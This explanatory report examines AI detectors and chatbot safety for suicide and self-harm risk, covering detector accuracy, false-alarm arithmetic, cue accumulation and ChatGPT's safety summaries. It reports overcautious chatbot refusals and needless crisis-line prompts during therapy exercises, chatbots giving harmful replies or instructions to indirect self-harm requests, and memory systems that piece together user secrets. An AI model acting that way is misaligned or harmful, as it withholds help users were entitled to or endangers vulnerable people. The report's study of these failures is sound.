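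MindGuard's advantage is less clear for suicide and self-harm. By default, MindGuard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, an open detector from OpenAI, each caught 15 of the 20 self-harm messages. They wrongly labelled 13 and 12 safe messages as self-harm, respectively. With only 20 self-harm messages, catching or missing one changes the sensitivity by five percentage points. MindGuard did better on harm to others, where it caught all 22 messages and OpenAI's detector caught 15. It is also much smaller, and therefore cheaper and faster to run on every message.

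Sword's detector also had some advantage because the company trained and tested it on the same definitions and on conversations with its own chatbots. The general-purpose detectors in the table worked from written instructions, and Llama Guard's did not quite match the test. They listed hopelessness, withdrawal and loss of interest as signs of self-harm risk, whereas the psychologists were supposed to label symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts as safe. This mismatch may have caused some of Llama Guard's false alarms.

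The researchers also did not run MindGuard on the same 1,134 messages with the history removed, so the study does not show how many of MindGuard's correct labels depended on the conversation. If most of the 42 unsafe messages were explicit, a detector without the history might have done nearly as well.

### Why Llama Guard looks so different in another study

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported a recall, or sensitivity, of only 0.34 for Llama Guard 3, 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation system and 0.03 for Google's ShieldGemma. The study that reported an AUROC of 0.970 measured something different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

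| | Farinhas and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector had to find | A user at risk of harming themselves or others | A harmful or inappropriate reply by a counsellor |
| Text | Each user message, with the conversation before it | Transcripts of counselling between people |
| Categories given to Llama Guard | Sword's | Meta's defaults |
| Threshold | Varied, including one set to reach 90% sensitivity | The detector's default decision |

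The first row matters most. A client who tells a kind counsellor about suicidal thoughts is a case to catch in Sword's test, but not in the other one. With a counsellor who belittles a client having a bad week at work, it is the other way round. A low score in the second study is therefore no evidence that a detector misses suicidal users. (The paper is not entirely consistent about its labels. The methods section describes marking transcripts for general categories such as harassment and self-harm, while the results concern toxic replies by the therapist.)

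Meta's default categories made the results worse. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3* documentation, the self-harm category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm. Someone asking for help does none of these things, and neither does a counsellor who is merely cold. The "Specialized Advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice, accounted for about 90% of Llama Guard's flags in the study, presumably because much of a counsellor's work is giving advice.

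As a result, Llama Guard's flags were little better than random. Kim and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.51. Since its sensitivity was 0.34, its specificity must be about two thirds, which means it flagged about a third of the harmful cases and about a third of the harmless ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model to find harmful replies. It caught 51% of them but, by the same calculation, also flagged about 35% of the harmless cases.

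The threshold also explains some of the gap. In Sword's own test, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only half of the unsafe messages at its default threshold, and only 7 of the 20 about self-harm. Its AUROC was high because it usually gave unsafe messages higher scores than safe ones, even when those scores were too low to trigger a flag. A company that kept the default would miss many users at risk. Lowering the threshold could fix much of this, but the company would need labelled conversations from its own product to choose a good one.

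### One message or the whole conversation

Some detectors use much less text than MindGuard. In July 2026, the Canadian research institute Mila released a guardrail with ROOST, an open-source safety organisation, that checks one chatbot reply at a time for encouragement of suicide or help with it. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports near-perfect results on 1,200 synthetic examples, and a recall of about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded ones. Because the guardrail does not process the user's message, it would not detect that a user was suicidal if the chatbot gave a harmless reply about something unrelated. Mila plans later versions that cover user messages and whole conversations.

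Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, sorted users' messages from 12 public datasets into six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse and risk-taking) or no crisis. Where a dataset contained conversations, they deleted the replies and joined the user's messages into a single input. This keeps the risk cues but removes what the user was responding to, which is what distinguishes the second and third users in the example above.

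Four experts labelled 206 of these inputs so that the researchers could choose a model to label the other 2,046. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's average agreement with the experts was 0.645, higher than the experts' average agreement with one another, 0.553. This does not show that the model is a better judge than the experts, because a rater who usually makes the most conventional choice can agree with each of four people more than they agree with one another. The model's agreement with individual experts ranged from 0.54 to 0.78.

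Some messages are too short to classify on their own. One user asked how to cause ringing in someone's ears, and GPT-4o mini labelled this as violent thoughts. Someone studying hearing could equally have asked the question, and only the earlier conversation could show whether the user meant harm.

The researchers also gave the messages to five models from 2024 and 2025, again without any history, and had GPT-4o mini grade the replies. For messages about self-harm, Grok 4 Fast gave a harmful reply 17.5% of the time, while GPT-5 nano's rate was at most 1.2% in every category. The models repeatedly mishandled indirect requests for information, sometimes answering neutrally or even with instructions, although they could recognise the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them.

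At the other extreme, a detector can wait for the conversation to end and judge all of it. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) describes such a system, ASTRA, which is GPT-5 with a prompt that defines eight kinds of risky behaviour, four by the user and four by an AI therapist. Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations, about half with 15 to 30 turns and the rest with 31 to 60. They made about half of the risky behaviours subtle, such as a user calling life pointless. Two raters labelled the conversations, and a third settled their disagreements.

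ASTRA found every conversation in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm, and raised no false alarms in that category. But only about 21 of the 100 conversations contained such thoughts, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. ASTRA did worse at judging the AI therapist, catching 74% of the cases in which the therapist encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it. For rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks, sensitivity was 79% in the first 50 conversations and 55% in the other 50, which the researchers ran with a slightly revised prompt. The revision didn't concern rudeness, and the 55% is based on only 11 cases, so the drop may be due to chance.

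The clinicians wrote these conversations to contain the behaviours on the list, which probably made them easier to classify than real ones. Szoke warns against treating the results as evidence that ASTRA is ready for use. Reading the whole conversation helps because later messages can clarify earlier ones. But in this form ASTRA, like Sona's detector, runs too late to change a reply. It also gives one verdict per category without identifying the turn where the problem began.

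### Clinicians disagree about where risk begins

Identifying that turn is difficult for people too. The three psychologists who labelled MindGuard's test messages agreed unanimously on 94.4% of them, but they would have done so on about 89% if each had labelled messages at random, calling 96.3% of them safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.57. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the 42 that were finally labelled unsafe.

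In July 2026, Sword Health published a more detailed study of the problem, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). Five psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79 on whether a conversation contained risk, but 0.60 on individual turns. In the 426 conversations where more than one psychologist saw risk, they placed its start at the same turn in 61.3%, one turn apart in 13.4%, and further apart in the remaining quarter.

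How good a detector looks depends on whether it is scored on whole conversations or individual turns. The company's system, which combines a detector based on MindGuard with a second model that double-checks each flag, had a sensitivity of 92% for whole conversations but only 57% for individual turns. For example, if the psychologists mark turns 6 to 10 as risky and the system flags only turns 8 and 9, it has found the risky conversation but only two of the five risky turns.

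When the system disagreed with the psychologists about when the risk began, it was nearly always late. Among 264 risky conversations, it first flagged risk at the same turn as they did in 146, earlier in 5 and later in 92, and it missed the other 21. Part of this delay comes from the scoring, because Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist marked it. The official start was therefore usually the earliest one any psychologist chose, and a typical psychologist would have put it later. Still, in 55 conversations the system was at least two turns late, and a user in acute danger may have received two inadequate replies by then.

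The choice of rule mattered even more for threats to other people. When the researchers required a majority of psychologists instead of just one, the positive predictive value for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%. Nearly half of the system's alarms in this category now counted as false, even though its decisions were the same. The results for self-harm barely changed.

In other studies, agreement among clinicians ranged from good to very poor, depending on what they had to judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated a chatbot safety test called VERA-MH, clinicians rated how safely chatbots behaved over whole conversations. Their agreement was 0.77, but they also had regular check-ins, which may have kept their standards aligned. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots in conversations with adolescents, agreement was 0.55, largely because the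 clinicians differed about when a safety criterion applied at all.

Expert agreement was lowest in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the study of three psychiatrists mentioned earlier. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and was worst for suicide and self-harm. By contrast, the experts in *Between Help and Harm* seldom confused suicidal ideation or self-harm with anything else, and disagreed mostly about whether an anxious person was in crisis. Experts may find it easier to recognise a suicidal message than to agree on the right reply to it.

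Some psychiatrists were also consistently stricter than others. Adding more raters would not remove these differences, because they probably reflect how much risk each psychiatrist is willing to tolerate. Whoever labels a detector's training data therefore has to decide how cautious the detector should be, and the detector will learn that level of caution from the labels.

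## How many false alarms would a good detector raise?

In the invented example used earlier to explain the scores, 100 of 1,000 conversations were risky, and two-thirds of the detector's flags were correct. Across all users of a general-purpose chatbot, a far smaller share of conversations is risky, so most of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of cases that are truly risky. Correct flags then make up sensitivity × p of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives:

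Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3.1%, the rates Farinhas and colleagues measured for MindGuard 8B. Suppose also that it classifies a million cases and that 0.15% of them are risky, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

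| | Risky cases | Safe cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 30,954 | 4% |
| Still flagged after a second check | 1,283 | 1,548 | 45% |

The detector finds 90% of risky cases, but 96% of its flags are false alarms. Its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, or one safe case in 740, for half of its flags to be right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

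### What a second check adds

The last row of the table shows the effect of a hypothetical second check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false alarms. This check misses another 68 risky cases, which lowers the overall sensitivity to 85.5%, but it removes more than 29,000 false alarms.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, so the second clears safe messages that the first wrongly flagged as often as it clears other safe messages. That is optimistic, because both could easily flag song lyrics, dark jokes and memories of an old crisis by mistake. If the second check kept half of the false alarms instead of 5%, only about 8% of the remaining flags would be right.

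Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested a real two-stage system in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. Their system looks for worrying behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have emotions, rather than for users at risk. A statistical model that takes little compute screens each reply, and a large language model then examines the suspicious ones. On 177 replies from Moore and colleagues' research on delusional conversations, 65.6% of the statistical model's flags were right when it was used alone, compared with 96.6% for the two models together. On conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the figure rose from 38.1% to 76.3%, although this estimate comes from only 100 flags. The statistical model used a looser threshold when paired with the language model, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the second check.

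The first stage also makes the second affordable. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, it reduced the language model's work by 97.1%.

The second check can also be a person. When ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation before anyone contacts the parents, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*. But with 800 million weekly users, the error rates in the table would produce about 26 million flags a week, too many for people to review, so a company would need a much more precise automatic filter first.

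### How errors add up over a conversation

A detector that checks every message has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of safe messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe conversation of *n* turns is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 3.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation is 47% over 20 turns and 79% over 50. To keep that chance at 3.1% over 20 turns, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.16% of harmless messages.

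In practice, errors cluster, so the same number of false alarms affects fewer people. Someone who writes in morbid metaphors may set off the detector repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. In 705 conversations from the research on delusional conversations, Akpinar and colleagues found that after their system flagged a behaviour, it flagged the same behaviour in the chatbot's next reply 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as it did overall. If false alarms about users clustered this strongly, and each depended only on the message before it, the 47% would fall only to between 40% and 44%.

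That is a rough guide, because some of Akpinar and colleagues' flags were correct and the flags concerned chatbots. Clustering by person could be much stronger. At the extreme, 3.1% of safe conversations would have a false alarm at every turn and the rest would have none. Most users would never notice the detector, but a few would find the chatbot almost unusable.

### Why the real rates will differ

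The table below applies the same detector and second check to four levels of prevalence.

| Where the prevalence comes from | Prevalence | Flags that are right: detector alone | Flags that are right: with second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 1.4% | 22% |
| ChatGPT users with explicit signs of planning or intent in a week | 0.15% | 4% | 45% |
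| Messages labelled unsafe in MindGuard's test | 3.7% | 53% | 95% |
| Adults in the Sona study who reported recent thoughts of death or self-harm | 13% | 81% | 99% |

Developers often test detectors on datasets in which danger is far more common than in ordinary use, as Sword Health did with MindGuard. If half of a detector's flags are confirmed in such a test, the share could be much lower after launch.

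The table keeps the error rates fixed, but these would change too. The 3.1% comes from psychologists playing patients, so even the safe messages were often about distress. In a general-purpose chatbot, most safe messages are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and a detector should wrongly flag fewer of them. Its sensitivity might also fall if real users hint at danger in ways the psychologists didn't.

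MindGuard's false positive rate is per message, whereas the 0.15% is a share of users per week. A safe user who sends 20 messages in a week gives the detector 20 chances to raise a false alarm. The million-case example therefore illustrates the effect of rarity but does not forecast ChatGPT's false alarms.

Psychiatry has long had the same problem with false alarms. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of many studies, found that specificity was generally above 90%, but positive predictive values were very low. Partly for this reason, guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*. A chatbot's detector has an easier task because it has to recognise what someone has already expressed rather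 than predict what they will do.

### When is an uncertain flag worth acting on?

A flag with a 4% chance of being right can still be worth acting on if responding to a safe user does little harm. Let *q* be the probability that a particular user is at risk. Let C_false be the harm from responding to a safe user, such as annoyance, embarrassment or a visit from the police, and let C_miss be the preventable harm from not responding to a user at risk.

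The expected cost of responding is (1 − q) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is q × C_miss. Responding is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a needless crisis banner does 1 unit of harm and a useful one prevents 100. The product should show the banner whenever the probability of risk exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Contacting a parent might prevent 400 units of harm, but a mistaken call could do 100 units of harm by exposing a private conversation and damaging the family's trust. The threshold for contacting a parent is then 100/500, or 20%. With these invented figures, a user with a 4% chance of being at risk should see the banner, but nobody should call their parents. If a second check raised the probability to 45%, the call would be justified too.

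C_miss covers only the harm that the response would prevent, which can be much less than the harm the user faces. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. A banner that few people use prevents less harm, so it needs a higher threshold than the small burden of showing it unnecessarily would alone suggest.

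The positive predictive value is also an average over all flags. If 4% of flags are correct overall, those with the highest scores may be correct half the time and those just above the threshold almost never. A developer therefore needs to know the probability of risk at each score. Probabilities estimated from a test set where risk is more common than in ordinary use will be too high.

Health services already use this reasoning. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, an economic analysis of American primary care found that safety planning with follow-up phone calls would be worth its cost even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the figure was 1.7%. A chatbot company could not simply copy these numbers, because they are based on future attempts and the cost of care, but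 they show that a warning can be worthwhile even when its positive predictive value is low.

For teenagers, OpenAI has chosen to risk some false alarms because it thinks alerting a parent is better than staying silent. It limits the harm by having people review the flags and contacting parents only when there are signs of acute distress.

### What a false alarm costs the user

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the product responds and how the user takes it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, which they defined broadly enough to include a change of subject or a suggestion to get help elsewhere. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them.

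One man had been telling a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. A woman felt ashamed the first time a safeguard stopped her, as if she had said something inappropriate. Another user became angry and sad, and compared the experience to losing a friend.

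False alarms can also make people hide suicidal thoughts. One professional said that clients sometimes stop confiding in her after she has to report that they are suicidal, because they don't want her to call the police again. A therapist may be able to rebuild that trust over the following sessions, but she doubted that a chatbot could. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear being taken to hospital against their will. If false alarms make users keep quiet, a detector tuned to catch more danger could have fewer disclosures to work from.

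These accounts show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Only 13 of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal themselves, and the scenarios that everyone rated came mostly from negative stories in the news and on Reddit. Even so, the average ratings were close to neutral. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users gave the refusals 3.64 and professionals gave them 4.07.

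### The argument against abrupt refusal

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a badly delivered safety response can itself cause harm, which they call abrupt refusal secondary harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot may come to feel safe with it and attached to it. When a safety rule takes effect, a scripted message with a crisis number replaces the warm replies, often when the person is most vulnerable. The person feels rejected and ashamed, and may become less willing to seek help from anyone. Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics treats as abandonment.

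They propose a gradual transition instead. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its limits in plain language and without blame, offer a choice of next steps, and make clear that the person can come back.

The only direct evidence for the argument is one anonymous post on the Chinese social network RedNote, by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot before a safety warning interrupted. The rest of the support is theory and earlier research, mostly on therapy with human therapists. Ni and Yang call their article a viewpoint, make no firm causal claims, and want trials that would also check whether a gentler transition prolongs dangerous conversations. Ni founded an organisation that explores the use of AI in mental health.

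The RedNote case may not have been a false alarm, since the warning concerned severe distress and a risk of self-harm. The argument is about how a chatbot responds, whereas the decision rule above assumes that responding to someone at risk does them no harm. If an abrupt message hurts them, the rule must subtract that harm from C_miss, which raises the threshold. If a response does people at risk more harm than good, it isn't worth giving, however probable the risk.

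Most current chatbots don't end the conversation this way, at least without the extra safeguards of a consumer product. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help. Every chatbot recommended help, and after the user declined it, 14 of the 17 offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies.

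The other three, two versions of Gemini Flash and Grok 4.7, kept recommending help, usually through all ten refusals, but seldom offered to continue the conversation. Across all the chatbots, only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from seeking it. Someone the detector had flagged by mistake would find ten replies urging help far more tiresome than one.

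### The case for some needless prompts

If Maya is giving up her cat because her new flat doesn't allow pets, and the chatbot helps with the note and asks how she is doing, the false alarm takes a few seconds of her time. The worst experiences in the interviews came when a chatbot withdrew its help or seemed to accuse the user. A developer can avoid both without making the detector less sensitive.

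People may also change their minds about a prompt to seek help. The user who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right, and wished he had listened sooner. In the survey, people expected refusals to be less harmful in the long term (an average of 4.07) than in the short term (3.49). The professionals generally preferred that a chatbot refer people elsewhere, even if this might feel like rejection, than try to handle a crisis by itself.

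Catching more danger doesn't always lead to more needless interventions. In tests, Areias and colleagues at Sword Health found that their company's safety system reduced inadequate responses to risk without increasing excessive ones or weakening rapport. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without its safety summaries. Both companies were testing their own systems, and OpenAI's result could easily miss bad experiences among the few people whom a summary wrongly describes as dangerous.

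Some needless prompts do harm even when polite. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) documents 274 cases in which models inappropriately brought up crisis lines or emergency services during controlled therapy exercises. One such exercise is prolonged exposure, in which a patient revisits a traumatic memory to learn that they can bear the distress. Gemini accounted for 139 of the cases and Claude Sonnet for only 2, so models evidently differ in how well they distinguish a painful exercise from an emergency.

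Several people whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused. Asking also provides a second check, which may share fewer errors with the detector than another model would, because the user's answer adds information that wasn't in the conversation. But someone who fears a visit from the police may say they are fine when they aren't.

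## How can a system add up weak signs over time?

Even if Maya answers that she is fine, a safeguard has to combine that evidence with what she said about her cat, her sleep, her classes and her family. There are four main ways to do this, and a product can use more than one.

| Method | What it catches | What it forgets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the detector the whole history | Tone, order and contradictions as well as the cues | Anything too far back to fit in the input | Processing the same text again and again |
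| Keep a running score that fades | Several cues close together | The user's words, and cues that come far apart | Little computing, but someone has to choose the weights and the rate of fading |
| Count distinct cues | Many different small problems | How serious or recent each one is | A list of cues drawn up in advance |
| Keep a written record | Cues from separate conversations | Whatever the writer of the record leaves out | Storing private notes that may be wrong |

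The simplest method is to give the detector the whole conversation so far at every turn, but the amount of text to process grows quickly. The detector will have processed 231 turns by the end of a 21-turn conversation, and 5,050 by the end of a 100-turn one. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, but long inputs still take a lot of it. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who had a model rate each turn by itself, noted that including the earlier turns would have required many more long calls to that model.

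A model can also make poor use of the text it has. Peart and colleagues cite a study that inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged the statements less reliably the later they appeared. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), chatbots acknowledged the risk more often as users disclosed more, but became less likely to direct them to a specific source of help.

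### What five weak cues are worth

The other methods need some idea of how much each cue should count. Odds make this easy to work out. Odds of 1 to 200 mean that there is one person at risk for every 200 who are not, a probability of about 0.5%. Each new cue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = share of people at risk who mention the cue / share of other people who mention it

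If 30% of people at risk and 10% of everyone else mention bad sleep, that cue has a ratio of 3. The table shows what happens when a user gives five cues that each have a ratio of 3. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cues so far | Odds | Probability of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 3 to 200 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 9 to 200 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 200 | 12% |
| 4 | 81 to 200 | 29% |
| 5 | 243 to 200 | 55% |

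A detector that judged each message separately would never give an estimate above 1.5%. The fifth cue is no stronger than the first, but it raises the estimate by 26 percentage points because the earlier cues have already made risk plausible. Under the previous section's invented costs, which set the threshold for contacting a parent at 20%, the fourth cue would be enough to justify contact.

### Cues that overlap

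This multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, both among people at risk and among everyone else. The depression cues in the Oxford experiment (withdrawal, poor concentration, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep) are clearly not independent, since a bad flu could cause all five.

Suppose that 30% of people at risk and 10% of others mention trouble concentrating, which also gives a ratio of 3. Among people who have already mentioned bad sleep, the shares might be 45% and 30%, a ratio of only 1.5, because tiredness makes it hard for anyone to concentrate. If the ratios for the other three cues also fall to 1.5, all five cues together raise the odds to about 15 to 200, a probability of 7% instead of 55%. At 7%, a chatbot could reasonably ask Maya how she is, but the risk is too low to justify phoning her parents under the same invented costs.

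In the extreme case, someone complains five times about the same bad night. That is only one cue, but a system that tripled the odds each time would reach 55%. Counting distinct cues avoids this mistake. The British domestic abuse checklist mentioned earlier counts "yes" answers, but practitioners may also refer a case with a lower count on their own judgement. A chatbot's counter would need a similar exception, because counting gives minor and grave signs the same weight. It would also still count poor sleep and poor concentration as two separate problems.

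Real signals can overlap a great deal. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their system on conversations from the research on delusions, different worrying behaviours appeared in the same chatbot reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would have if they were independent. Those were the chatbot's behaviours, and users' risk cues may overlap less. To correct for the overlap, a developer would have to estimate how much weight to give each combination of cues, which takes many labelled conversations with people at risk. Such conversations are rare, so there is good reason to doubt any exact probability from such a system.

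### How fast old evidence should fade

A running score adds up the evidence and lets it fade:

New score = d × old score + weight of the new cue

Here *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old score survives each step. If the weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, adding weights is the same as multiplying ratios, so the score can be turned back into odds. (Setting *d* to 1 and giving every new kind of cue the same weight turns the score into a simple count.)

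The choice of *d* matters a lot. The next table compares two rates of fading, which halve a cue's weight every week or every four weeks. It assumes that the five cues are independent.

| Situation | Weight halves every week | Weight halves every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Five cues, one a week, on the day of the fifth | 4% | 21% |
| Five cues on one day, four weeks later | 0.7% | 7% |

The fast-fading score would almost certainly miss a slow decline. Even if the user gave one new cue every week for a year, the estimate would never rise above 4.3%, the level that two fresh cues produce. The slower score detects the decline, but it also still flags someone as a possible risk a month after one terrible day, so no single fading rate works for both people.

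Signs of recovery, like the passage of time, can lower an estimate, because they have a likelihood ratio below 1. If Maya mentions that she is sleeping again and has gone back to her classes, and safe people say such things three times as often as people at risk, an estimate of 55% falls to 29%. "I'm fine" should count for much less when it answers a direct question about suicide. If 90% of safe people would say it, and 60% of people at risk would too, the estimate falls only from 55% to 45%.

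Acute signs need a separate rule, so that neither the passage of time nor a run of cheerful messages can cancel them. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used such a rule to score chatbots over 20-turn simulated conversations. A chatbot that missed even one turn in which the user described planning or attempting suicide could not get the top rating, however well it handled the other turns.

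A system may also need more than one score. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) proposes two, both calculated from the chatbot's replies. The first measures whether the replies are moving in a direction typical of harmful conversations, and the second measures how emotionally intense they are. A conversation that has been bleak from the start might score low on the first measure, because nothing is changing, but it should score higher on the second.

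### OpenAI's safety summaries

A chatbot can use a written record, unlike a score of 29%, to work out what to ask about. The record can also carry that information into a later conversation. The best-known example is ChatGPT's safety summaries, which OpenAI announced in May 2026.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which stores details such as a user's job or food preferences. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when the model should write a note, how much of the past the note should cover and how long ChatGPT should use it. OpenAI has not announced the time limit.

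When a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the summary to interpret the concern. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer. Maya's remark about her family might affect the reply to her message about the cat, but only if the system had classified the remark as serious enough to record.

OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, and reported how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

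| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update also included new policies and training that helped ChatGPT notice warning signs within a conversation, so the summaries may have contributed little to the result in the first row.

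OpenAI gave no starting rates, so nobody outside the company can work out how often ChatGPT still fails. If ChatGPT had given the intended response in 20% of the long suicide and self-harm conversations, a 50% improvement would bring it to 30%. If it had started at 60%, it would now succeed in 90%. OpenAI might also have meant 50 percentage points, in which case 20% would have become 70%. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have failed in at least a third of these conversations before the update if the improvement was relative, and in at least half if it was in percentage points.

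The company also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not explain who or what did the grading, and an average can hide serious mistakes about whether someone is suicidal. A score of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest possible mark.

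OpenAI's check on everyday chats, described earlier, is mildly reassuring about side effects, but it did not cover the rare conversations in which a mistaken summary would matter most.

No one outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of the summaries. The closest is a broader test of the teenage version of ChatGPT, which launched in August 2026. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert reached the parent's side. The test doesn't show how the summaries affected ChatGPT's replies, which would be hard for an outsider to measure because users cannot switch the summaries off to make a comparison.

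### Why GPT-5.5 could improve and still do badly

A few weeks after OpenAI announced these gains, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in only 3% of the Oxford conversations with spread-out cues. Both results can be true because they measure different things.

The Oxford users never said anything acute, and their last request, for help with a weekend away, contained nothing dangerous to refuse. OpenAI's update targeted cases where earlier signs of suicidal or violent intent change the meaning of a later request. A model could get much better at spotting those cases without becoming any more likely to ask about a user's sleep when the user wants help planning a holiday. The Oxford standard was also demanding, and GPT-5.5 would have done far better on a test that accepted a gentle suggestion of support.

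Peart and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 outside ChatGPT, so it had no safety summaries. Adding them might not have helped much, because everything the Oxford users said was already in the same conversation. And a large improvement can still leave a low success rate if the rate was low enough to begin with.

To find out how much each of these differences matters, someone could run the Oxford scripts in ChatGPT itself, first in one conversation and then with the cues spread over several days. OpenAI could run the same test with the summaries turned off.

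### The privacy of a risk record

Adding up cues means inferring something the user never said, which privacy researchers treat as a danger. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a test of 288 invented cases in which harmless details from separate sessions together reveal something sensitive. One session might contain only a date, another only a code, and a third the code's general meaning. The user's later request never requires the secret, but all six memory systems tested put the details together in some cases. Deleting sensitive statements from each session would not prevent this, because no session contains one. A suicide safeguard has to make such connections on purpose, so its designers must decide who can see the result and for how long.

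ChatGPT's users have much less control over safety information than over ordinary memories. They can review, correct and delete what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations for safety, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* also explains. A temporary chat stays out of the user's history but can still draw on this safety information, and OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. None of these help pages describes a way to check whether a safety summary exists, or to correct or delete one.

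The people most determined to hurt themselves might be the first to use an off switch, which is a good reason not to offer one, but that reason doesn't apply to letting people see and correct their records. Someone who found a note saying they had seemed suicidal one evening might feel watched and stop confiding in the chatbot, but they might also point out that it had misunderstood. Saltz and Leibowicz note that American health-privacy law generally doesn't protect what people tell chatbots, and that users generally have no proper way to consent to how companies handle these disclosures.

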